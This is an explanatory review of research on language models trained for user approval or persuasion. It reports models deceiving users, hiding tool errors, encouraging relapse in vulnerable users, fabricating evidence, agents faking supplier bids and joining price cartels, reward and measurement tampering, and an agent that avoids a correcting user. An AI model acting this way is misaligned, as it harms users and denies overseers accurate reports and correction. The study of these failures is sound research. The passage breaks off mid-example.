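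Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the ratings of simulated users. The model is a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. In the first experiments, all the simulated users were gameable, meaning that a model could get positive feedback from them by harmful means.

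### Four kinds of conversation

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a temptation, such as drugs, gambling or theft | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | To hide the error |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the risks |
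| Political questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these settings, enough that the model in training never met the same one twice. Another language model played the user. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The current model holds a large batch of conversations, each from a different opening.
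2. The simulated user rates each of its replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treat the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having received a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs down, and ignore the rest.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

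The algorithm can reinforce a harmful reply only if the model happens to produce one, and the safety-trained model rarely did so at first, except in action advice. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was considering selling medicines from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

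In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and users gave poor ratings when the model told them so. The trained model sometimes reported a successful booking instead, which earned a good rating because users rated it before they could find out that they had no ticket. At other times it questioned whether the user should make the trip, or kept asking for details as if it had not yet tried to book.

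Action advice is the clearest case of steering an event. The model's advice affects the probability that the simulated user takes the harmful action partway through the conversation. Users who take it have a pleasant experience and give higher ratings afterward. Training greatly increased the share of users who took the action, so the model was changing what users did as well as what they thought of its messages.

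In therapy talk, users already want to gamble or drink, so the model only has to agree. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming", which exploits a flaw in how people give feedback. They distinguish it from feedback tampering, which they associate with deeper, more lasting changes in people, such as in their values.

Similar results appeared with other models and another training algorithm. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Training only on the best-rated conversations had a similar effect, though more slowly and less reliably.

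### Two users in a hundred

Probably not everyone who tells a chatbot about a drug problem wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues expanded the therapy setting to include users who rated sound advice highly. The model received notes about each user, as a chatbot with a memory might. The notes on gameable users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while those on the others suggested that they made their own decisions.

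When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. Training for approval favours this targeting because a model that can tell the two groups apart can win the approval of both, whereas one that encouraged harmful behaviour in everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%.

The model could learn to target gameable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one version, half the users were gameable, and the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes used the word "gullible", possibly because that word had made it more careful. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from their later replies. It behaved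 harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others, so a model that is bad at identifying its targets can harm other people too.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect this behavior. Williams and colleagues ran two benchmarks for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them, and one for toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even when all the users in training had been gameable. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

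The benchmarks include tasks such as answering quiz questions, commenting on a poem and finishing sentences. None of these resembles a message from a vulnerable person seeking permission to relapse, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Averaging also makes the behaviour harder to detect, because a model that behaved harmfully in every conversation with 2% of users would still behave well in 98% of conversations.

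The harmful behaviour sometimes spread beyond its original setting. For example, the model trained on action advice consistently lied about bookings, although its training included no booking tasks. To find targeted behaviour, evaluators may still need conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer has.

### Safety data and a judge with a veto

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training, using examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies from two public datasets. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour did not fall much. The safety data did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on them might have thought the problem was solved.

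The second approach used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge. Before each update, the judge read the conversations and vetoed any that it considered harmful, however much the user had liked them. The researchers tried four versions:

- a general instruction to look for harm
- a longer set of written principles
- a harm rating from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the general instruction, with vetoed conversations used as negative examples instead of being thrown away

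Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of the filter was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often let this behaviour through, even though it had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions classed hiding errors from the user as deceptive.

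If the judge in such a filter recognises lies but not diversions, training selects for diversions, because they become the best available way to please a user whose booking has failed. Diversions are also harder for the user to detect. A traveller with a false confirmation will eventually discover that there is no ticket, but one who decides to stay at home may never suspect anything.

The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings. The judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, and those that remained were much milder. But training on these borderline cases still pushed the model toward harmful behavior, and it went on to produce replies that the judge would have vetoed.

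Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy model to write private reasoning before replying. One simulated user had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of losing his job. When notes about him described him as dependent on the chatbot, the reasoning included a plan to validate his beliefs so that he would keep coming back, and the reply told him to take a small hit. When the notes described him as willing to examine his addiction, the model answered the same message supportively and warned him against relapse.

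In most cases the reasoning justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers had never rewarded the model for its reasoning, so they suggest that training on the replies had distorted the reasoning too. The reasoning is weak evidence of what the model intended, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and the prompt had told the model to keep looking for deeper motives. The difference between the two replies is stronger evidence of targeting, since only the character notes had changed.

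### When larger models do more harm

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found that greater capability helped safety-trained models resist this pressure in some cases and made them better at exploiting people in others. They trained 11 chat models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters in versions of the therapy, action-advice and political settings, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. A separate model scored how strongly each reply encouraged the harmful behaviour or, in the political setting, took the user's side. They measured exploitation as the largest gap during training between the scores for gameable users and those for other users.

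| Setting | Chatbot's role | Sign that a user is gameable | Correlation of size with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Therapist | Stated in the notes | −0.84 |
| Action advice | General assistant | Tone of the message | +0.81 |
| Political questions | General assistant | Tone of the message | +0.72 |

These are rank correlations, so −1 would mean a larger model always exploited gameable users less. The political correlation is the least robust, because leaving out a single model could reduce it to 0.12.

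Therapy talk and action advice both involve people considering something harmful, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed action advice step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Just telling the model it was a therapy chatbot removed the positive correlation with size. Adding notes that described the gameable users as vulnerable moved the correlation slightly further, but the results varied widely. In the last step, the researchers drew both groups' messages from the same pool, so tone no longer distinguished the groups. The correlation then came close to the negative one in therapy talk.

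They propose that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution, such as a therapist's role or a statement that someone is vulnerable, but are also better at noticing that a user wants permission and at learning to give it. Which ability matters more depends on the setting. This account fits the experiment well, although the correlations come from only 11 models, all far smaller than today's leading ones.

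Models could also please gameable users without giving harmful replies. In therapy conversations, the larger models' best-rated replies to these users were considerably less harmful than those of the smaller models. Eshuijs and colleagues then analysed about 15,600 replies to see which features went with high ratings. In the therapy and action-advice settings, replies that asked the user questions were rated higher, while those that urged caution or referred the user to a professional were rated lower. A model could therefore gain approval by showing interest in the user instead of encouraging a relapse.

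Differences in the harm score accounted for 65% of the variation in ratings for political questions, 29% for action advice and only 5% for therapy talk. The therapy figure may be low only because the models wrote too few harmful replies for the effect of encouragement on the simulated users to show. Within each model family, the model with the highest therapy ratings was still the most harmful.

### Learning only from its own replies

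Eshuijs and colleagues used on-policy training, in which a model learns only from replies it generated itself. For each message, the algorithm reinforced the better-rated of five replies. If safety training has made harmful replies very unlikely, all five will usually be safe, so the algorithm has nothing harmful to reinforce.

To check that this protection came from safety training and not from model size, they repeated the therapy experiment with two models of about seven billion parameters that had been trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as these two showed little or no exploitation.

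The KTO experiments also used the model's own replies, but they compared conversations from many different openings and kept only those with the highest and lowest ratings. A single unusual harmful reply could therefore enter the training data if it was rated highly. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that this gives safety training less chance to act as a buffer. They also conclude that the buffer is absent when a model learns from replies written by someone else. This inference is reasonable but untested, because they trained every model with the same on-policy method.

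The buffer can also fail without warning. A four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family became no more exploitative during the first half of therapy training. Its exploitation then rose sharply and ended above that of the two smallest Qwen models. Before training, it had looked just as safe as the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, which remained much less harmful.

Most of the safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues examined were also poor predictors of exploitation. A low sycophancy score was robustly associated with less exploitation in action advice, but it was of little use for therapy talk. Developers may have to run the training in the intended setting to find out what it does.

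### Can simulated users stand in for people?

No real users rated the replies in these experiments, and some of the simulated circumstances are hard to believe, such as a booking tool that fails every time and harmful choices that turn out well. In one of the rating prompts used by Eshuijs and colleagues, the user wants a drink and is looking for a reason to justify it, so a rater given that prompt will naturally favour encouragement.

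The ratings also depend on which model plays the user. When Eshuijs and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate a sample of the same replies, only 12% of its ratings were within one point of the originals. The harm scores were more dependable. When the three researchers scored 150 replies themselves, the judge model's scores agreed with theirs almost as well as their own scores agreed with one another.

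Williams and colleagues respond that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be. The targeting result means only a small minority of real users would have to give such feedback. They may do so because they like validation, because they rate a reply before its consequences arrive, or because they can't see what the system did. Some might even reward harmful replies on purpose. Repeatedly releasing such a model to real users would also be expensive and, in these settings, ethically questionable.

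The reply is most convincing for the booking experiment, because even users who aren't gullible would believe a false confirmation when the error is hidden from them. In the therapy experiment, a few real users might plausibly reward encouragement, but it is less clear that training would pick up their preferences. The simulated users rated every response, and each rating was an average over the user model's likely scores. Real users rate few responses and are less consistent, so training could miss the preferences of 2% of them unless the service collects a great many ratings.

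Some evidence also comes from real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied human evaluators who judged answers to factual and coding questions. According to Williams and colleagues, the results showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback could lead models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right.

Williams and colleagues consider the study with evaluators a conservative guide to what would happen with users. A model usually knows nothing about the particular evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can use only tricks that work on evaluators in general. A user may reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, which a model could use to target them. This is a good argument about targeting, but it doesn't settle how easy users are to deceive, because they often know more than an evaluator about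 their own circumstances. The study also involved lower stakes. It shows that training can produce answers that mislead real people, but not that real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use.

### Where sycophancy begins

In the political setting, the model was already highly sycophantic before it trained on users' approval. Researchers have often blamed earlier training on people's preferences between answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this with three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage. After learning to predict text (the base model), each went through instruction tuning on example conversations and then preference training. On a test of how often a model sides with the user's stated opinions, where 50% would be neutral, the results were:

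| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

They also measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and how much it flatters and validates users when giving personal advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the model's sycophancy score after instruction tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the others. OLMo's opinion score rose most after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

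Yang and colleagues next looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanied sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly the training data produced it. On average, preference data and instruction data produced it to a similar degree. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples, and the four datasets that produced the pattern most strongly were all instruction datasets. This evidence is only suggestive, and strengthening the pattern in OLMo barely increased its sycophancy at the setting the researchers chose.

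Human preferences may still have contributed indirectly to the sycophancy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger models wrote much of the instruction data, and those models had been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that appears to come from example conversations could therefore have come from human preferences used to train another company's model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give preferences a more direct role. They study a standard idealised form of training that seeks high reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The trained model gives a reply y with probability

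π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(βr(y)),

where π₀ is the probability before training, r is the reward and β is how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it 30% of the time. If every agreeing reply earns one point more than every correction, and β is 2, agreement rises to 76%. If corrections earn one point more, it falls to about 5%. Optimisation thus amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create it.

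The formula also suggests why safety training can delay harmful behaviour without preventing it. If the starting model agreed in only one of every thousand replies, the same training would raise agreement to 0.7%. But if developers repeated the training, starting each round from the latest model, agreement would reach about 75% after four rounds. This assumes that training includes even very rare replies, which real training can miss.

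In the idealised model, the bias in the reward comes from the people who compare answers. Shapira and colleagues show that it depends on the average strength of their preference for agreement over correction, measured in log odds, rather than on how often agreement wins. For example, evaluators might prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine ordinary corrections 60% of the time, but to one excellent correction only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer would win most comparisons overall, but the learned reward would on average favour the corrections because evaluators prefer the excellent one so strongly.

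They then tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, agreeing with the user earned a higher reward on average than correcting the user. They also had a model write several replies to each question and chose the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement earned more and fell on the rest.

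These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues. If the reward favours agreement on some questions and correction on others, preference training could raise a model's average sycophancy, lower it or leave it about the same. The remaining disagreement is about which stage of training contributes most to sycophancy, and the answer might be different for ordinary assistants than for models rewarded with users' own approval.

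Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards will favor sycophantic answers more strongly when the person who asks a question also judges the answers. Someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that confirms it, while an independent evaluator may not share the belief. Users who give a thumbs up are always judging answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the conjecture, but a developer could test it by training one model on users' ratings and another on independent evaluators' ratings of the same answers.

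## Language models trained or told to persuade, sell and win votes

A developer can reward a model for whether a user liked its reply, as recorded by a thumbs up, or for how the reply affected someone, such as whether they now believe a claim, bought a product or chose a candidate. Honest persuasion is hard to tell from dishonest persuasion in an open-ended debate because nobody has a complete list of the facts the model was entitled to use.

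### A courtroom with a fixed record

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, avoided this difficulty with a courtroom game. The game uses 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each trial comes with a numbered list of evidence, so an auditor can check whether the model playing the prosecutor has invented any. The prosecutor makes three speeches to a juror played by another language model. The juror can't see the list and states a probability of guilt after each speech.

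The reward is

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f,

where μ₀ is the juror's probability of guilt at the start, μ₃ is the probability after the third speech, and f is a score for using the correct format. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the prosecutor told the truth. A neutral juror starts at 50%. A stubborn juror starts at 10%, with instructions to demand overwhelming evidence.

Wei and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 100 trials not used in training. Before training, the smaller model raised the stubborn juror's estimate of the probability of guilt by an average of 49 percentage points, and the larger model raised it by 37. After training, both raised it by 86 points, so a juror who began at 10% ended at about 96%. During training, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In one theft case, the trained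 4-billion-parameter model cited surveillance video from a pub, although the latest trials in the collection date from 1913.

The smaller model fabricated evidence in nearly every game after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games after training against the neutral one. The fabrication also carried over to two games the models had not trained on, one in which a seller describes a house and one in which a nutritionist advises a patient.

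Lying is unusually safe in this game. The prosecutor is told to be honest, but the juror is told that whatever evidence the prosecutor reveals is true, and there is no defence lawyer to object. The results are therefore good evidence of what a model learns from this reward when its lies go unchecked, but weaker evidence about cases where the audience can check them.

### Honest arguments also paid

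Wei and colleagues used a list of 42 strategies, adapted from earlier research, to track how the models persuaded. They class 31 as aligned, including logical appeals, expert endorsements and storytelling, and the other 11 as misaligned. Four of the misaligned strategies distort the facts (false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours). The other seven are coercive and include threats, impersonating an authority, misstating the burden of proof, and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to conclude.

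The boundary between aligned and misaligned strategies is debatable. The aligned list includes time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and priming, which often works without the person noticing. Some of these would count as manipulation under definitions philosophers have proposed, so counting only the misaligned strategies may underestimate the problem.

Wei and colleagues then analysed 8,800 games in which the models had received varied instructions, sometimes to use a single named strategy. They checked which strategies were associated with a more convinced juror, adjusting for the case, the model and the type of instructions. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive associations, but several aligned strategies, including logical appeals, also had positive associations.

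So the models could also have raised their reward without fabricating, by arguing better from the real evidence, but the formula didn't favour this. Wei and colleagues suggest that training favours whichever rewarding behaviour is easiest to discover. Fabrication was easy to discover because the models already did it about once a game. The analysis doesn't show that honest argument alone could have moved the juror as far, because one speech can contain both sound logic and an invented witness.

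### Lying and failing to notice

Wei and colleagues call a fabricated claim deception if the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support it but presents it anyway, and hallucination if the model doesn't recognise this. To tell the two apart, they collected fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. In one version of the test, the model was given the evidence and answered outside the game. In the other, it was put back in the trial as prosecutor, and the judge required a truthful answer.

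They found signs of both. The models' fabrications became easier to recognise as false later in training. But given the same set of claims, models with more training accepted more of them as true. Every model also made more errors as prosecutor than outside the game, which Wei and colleagues take as evidence that pressure increases hallucination. The errors outside the game support their view that some fabrication is not deliberate, but the errors in the trial are harder to interpret, because a model that had learned to lie to the court might also lie when the judge questioned it.

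When Wei and colleagues added training in recognising false claims, the models became almost perfect at identifying fabrications but used nearly as many misaligned strategies as before. This suggests that the models weren't fabricating only because they couldn't recognise false claims. They were still rewarded for moving the juror, so they had no incentive to leave out a claim they could identify as false.

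### Guidance and penalties

Another approach was to give the models a prompt listing the permitted and forbidden strategies. Before training, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Combining the prompt with fine-tuning on honest speeches by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini reduced it by 45% and 16%, respectively. Most of the benefit disappeared once the models were trained to change others' beliefs, although those fine-tuned on GPT-5.4-mini's speeches stayed somewhat more honest. Some models correctly identified the forbidden strategies in their written reasoning just before using them in their speeches.

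Penalties had a more lasting effect because they changed the reward itself. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for every misaligned strategy an auditing model found in a game. A stubborn juror's probability can rise by at most 0.9, so three misaligned strategies would cancel the largest possible gain. After 200 training steps, the number of misaligned strategies had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. However, the models' effect on the juror had grown by only 27% and 26%, compared with 76% and 132% under the original reward and prompt.

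The penalties reduced coercion more than distortion, possibly because each strategy incurred the penalty only once per game. A model that had already invented one witness incurred no further penalty for inventing a second.

Combining the penalty with the list of strategies and the honest examples worked best. Misaligned strategies fell by 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one, while the effect on the juror grew by 31% and 49%. The resulting balance between persuasion and honesty was similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

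The same auditor imposed the penalties and counted the strategies afterwards, so the models may partly have learned to avoid detection. Human annotators reviewed its verdicts on 30 games, including some from models trained with penalties, and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. That makes widespread evasion less likely, though the sample is small.

### Competing for customers, voters and likes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) rewarded models for writing messages that people would choose over a competing message. The study used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of US congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

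For each source, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message that the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people would say about the two messages. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Harm | Before | After | Relative change |
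|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported figures | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |

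El and Zou call the unsupported figures disinformation, because they are numbers that don't appear in the source.

The absolute increases were small. The 189% rise means about three more posts in every hundred contained an unsupported figure, and the 14% rise means about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. Increases of this size could still matter to a company that sends millions of messages, but most of the trained models' output contained neither problem.

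The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* also pairs some gains and harms that come from different models or training methods. For example, it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the 6.3-point gain came from a Llama model trained without text feedback, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

The idea that success required dishonesty is weaker when the two are compared for the same model and task. When the Qwen model was trained without text feedback, misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose by 57%, but its share of sales hardly changed. The Llama model's social media posts became more popular while containing fewer unsupported figures. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose on average, but unsupported figures in campaign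 speeches did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

They checked one result with 38 real people, who compared the Llama model's pitches for 49 products from before and after training with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of their choices, almost exactly the share in the simulation. This is useful evidence that a model can learn from simulated customers how to appeal to real ones. It is weak evidence on whether deception helped, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 pitches would have been misleading.

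### Training on changes in real people's opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A model with web search then checked the accuracy of the factual claims, and its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

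The researchers used two methods to make two Llama models more persuasive, both based on data from earlier conversations. They fine-tuned the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. They also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The second method is closer to an outcome reward, although it selects among a model's replies without retraining the model that writes them.

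Imitation raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but did not significantly increase persuasion. Selection by the reward model, which favored opinion change, increased persuasion by 2.3 points on the 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. This drop in accuracy was far smaller than the rise in fabrication in the courtroom.

The difference may lie in what persuaded each audience. In the courtroom, fabricated evidence was associated with larger changes in belief. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones had no detectable extra effect. When they told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Unlike the juror,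 these participants were not told to believe whatever they heard.

The inaccuracy therefore seems to be a by-product of making more claims in a conversation. That is better than a reward for lying, but listeners still hear the inaccurate claims. In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The models made about 22 claims in each, more than most people could check while talking. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate persuasive effect remained.

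### Against expert persuaders

How much reward a model could gain by influencing people depends on how persuasive it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders who had cash incentives to succeed. The researchers told the AI systems to use facts and evidence but did not train them to persuade.

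One group of opponents was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, the AI still had an advantage of 4.1 points.

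That advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, about 50 words every minute and a half. This fits the earlier finding about the number of claims. A limit on length might be a simple safeguard, but the researchers did not train a model under the limit, and a model rewarded for persuasion could find other ways to persuade people within 50 words.

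The AI systems also raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers did. Donations are easy to record, so a charity could use them as a training reward without asking donors what they thought of the conversation.

### Agents told to maximise profit

Vending-Bench 2, a test by the start-up Andon Labs, also gives models a financial goal. Each model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the work as managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, the model starts with $500 and its score is its final bank balance.

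In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached a record average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that the model had fabricated supplier bids while doing so. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had recently said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both claims could be true, since a model can be honest in most tests and still lie when it has a strong financial goal.

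In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a post about another Anthropic model, Andon Labs argues that models misbehave if their training environment rewards them for it, and then rationalise what they did. The courtroom experiment makes the first part of that theory plausible, but Vending-Bench can't confirm it, because the test uses the bank balance only to score the model, not to train it. Wei and colleagues knew the reward and compared the same model before and after training. Andon Labs tests other companies' finished models, so it can't tell whether a lie comes from an earlier reward, from the instruction to make money, or from the model treating the business as a game.

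Comparing one model with another doesn't show whether honesty lowers earnings either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than its predecessors and behaved better, though it still joined price cartels. It might have earned less because it was more honest, but it also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate test, so it may have been less capable at some of these tasks.

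## Tampering with the measurement of the outcome

In Vending-Bench the score is the bank balance, so a model that lies to its suppliers still has to end the year with the money. Most outcome rewards depend instead on a separate record of what happened, such as a survey answer, a log file or a test result. A system that can affect this record may be able to raise its reward without achieving the outcome.

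Measurement tampering is different from using a bad measure, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the company that trains Ana's assistant rewards it for how long she stays in the job, and the assistant persuades her to sign a lease she can't afford to break. She stays but is unhappy. The employment record is accurate, but the company was wrong to treat staying as a sign of satisfaction. Now suppose she resigns after a month and the assistant edits the database to show that she is still there. This record is false, however good the measure is. A more secure database would prevent the false entry, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from persuading her to sign the lease.

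Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a well-known case of a bad measure. An AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle the checkpoints for points, which the game counted correctly, and never finished the race.

### Changing the reward function or its inputs

A reward function is usually a program that takes in information about the world and returns a number. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish changing this program from corrupting the information it receives. They analyse both with causal diagrams like the one for Ana's assistant.

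Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want only diamonds, so they intend a = 1 and b = −1. But each number has a square on the grid that flips its sign when the agent steps on it. An agent that maximises its total reward makes both numbers positive and collects rocks as well as diamonds.

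One remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by the reward function it has while planning. S_t is the state of the world at step t, and Θ_t is the version of the function in force then. An ordinary agent planning at step k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over future steps, and the modified agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). For example, the present function might give a reward of 1 for a diamond and −1 for a rock, and a switch might raise the reward for a rock to 10. Pressing the switch and pushing in three rocks would yield 30 under the new function but −3 under the present one, so the modified agent has no reason to press it.

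Two versions of this agent treat correction differently. The first accounts for how a new reward function would change its later actions, so it has an incentive to protect the present one, even from its users. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid where the function wrongly rewards rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it to reward diamonds. The first version avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The second plans as if the present function will govern all its later actions, so it gains nothing by protecting the function or changing it. It doesn't avoid the user, and it ends up gathering diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let users change it. For most outcome rewards the second version seems safer, because designers rarely get such a reward right at the first attempt.

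Neither version removes the incentive to corrupt the inputs. In another grid, the reward function's only input is the view from the agent's camera, and the agent can cover the lens with pictures of diamonds. This does not change the reward function, so having the agent judge plans by the current function does not help. That function returns its highest reward when the camera shows four pictures of diamonds.

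Designers could remove this second incentive by basing the reward on the agent's own estimate of the state of the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that predicts well has to keep track of where the diamonds really are, since the pictures may come off later. A reward function applied to this estimate would find no diamonds in the goal area. But this works only if the function interprets the estimate correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

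Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat a user's feedback as evidence about a fixed goal, not as the goal itself. Such an agent gains nothing by falsifying the feedback, but it does gain from more information, and they warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. None of these designs corrects a badly chosen reward. The designs also depend on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

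*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging by present values into a training method. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. It then scores both copies' behaviour using the agent's present estimate of long-term reward, and keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. If the estimate is always within ε of the true value, the method rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε.

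In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, ordinary learners exploited faulty rewards, while the modified learners performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs some initial experience free of cheating, which Opryshko and colleagues collected for the grids in versions with no opportunity to cheat. In one grid, which tests corrupted inputs, the agent should water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. To score the two copies in this grid, the researchers supplied a model of the environment without the illusion. This fits the theory, in which judging by present values does not protect against false observations.

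### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) change which action the feedback applies to. A supervisor rates each proposed action, taking its long-term consequences into account, so the agent needs to consider only the next rating.

Suppose an assistant can answer a question, which the supervisor would rate 5, or alter the rating software, which the supervisor would rate 0. Altering the software adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training that rating applies to the action just taken, so tampering earns 10 and answering earns 5.

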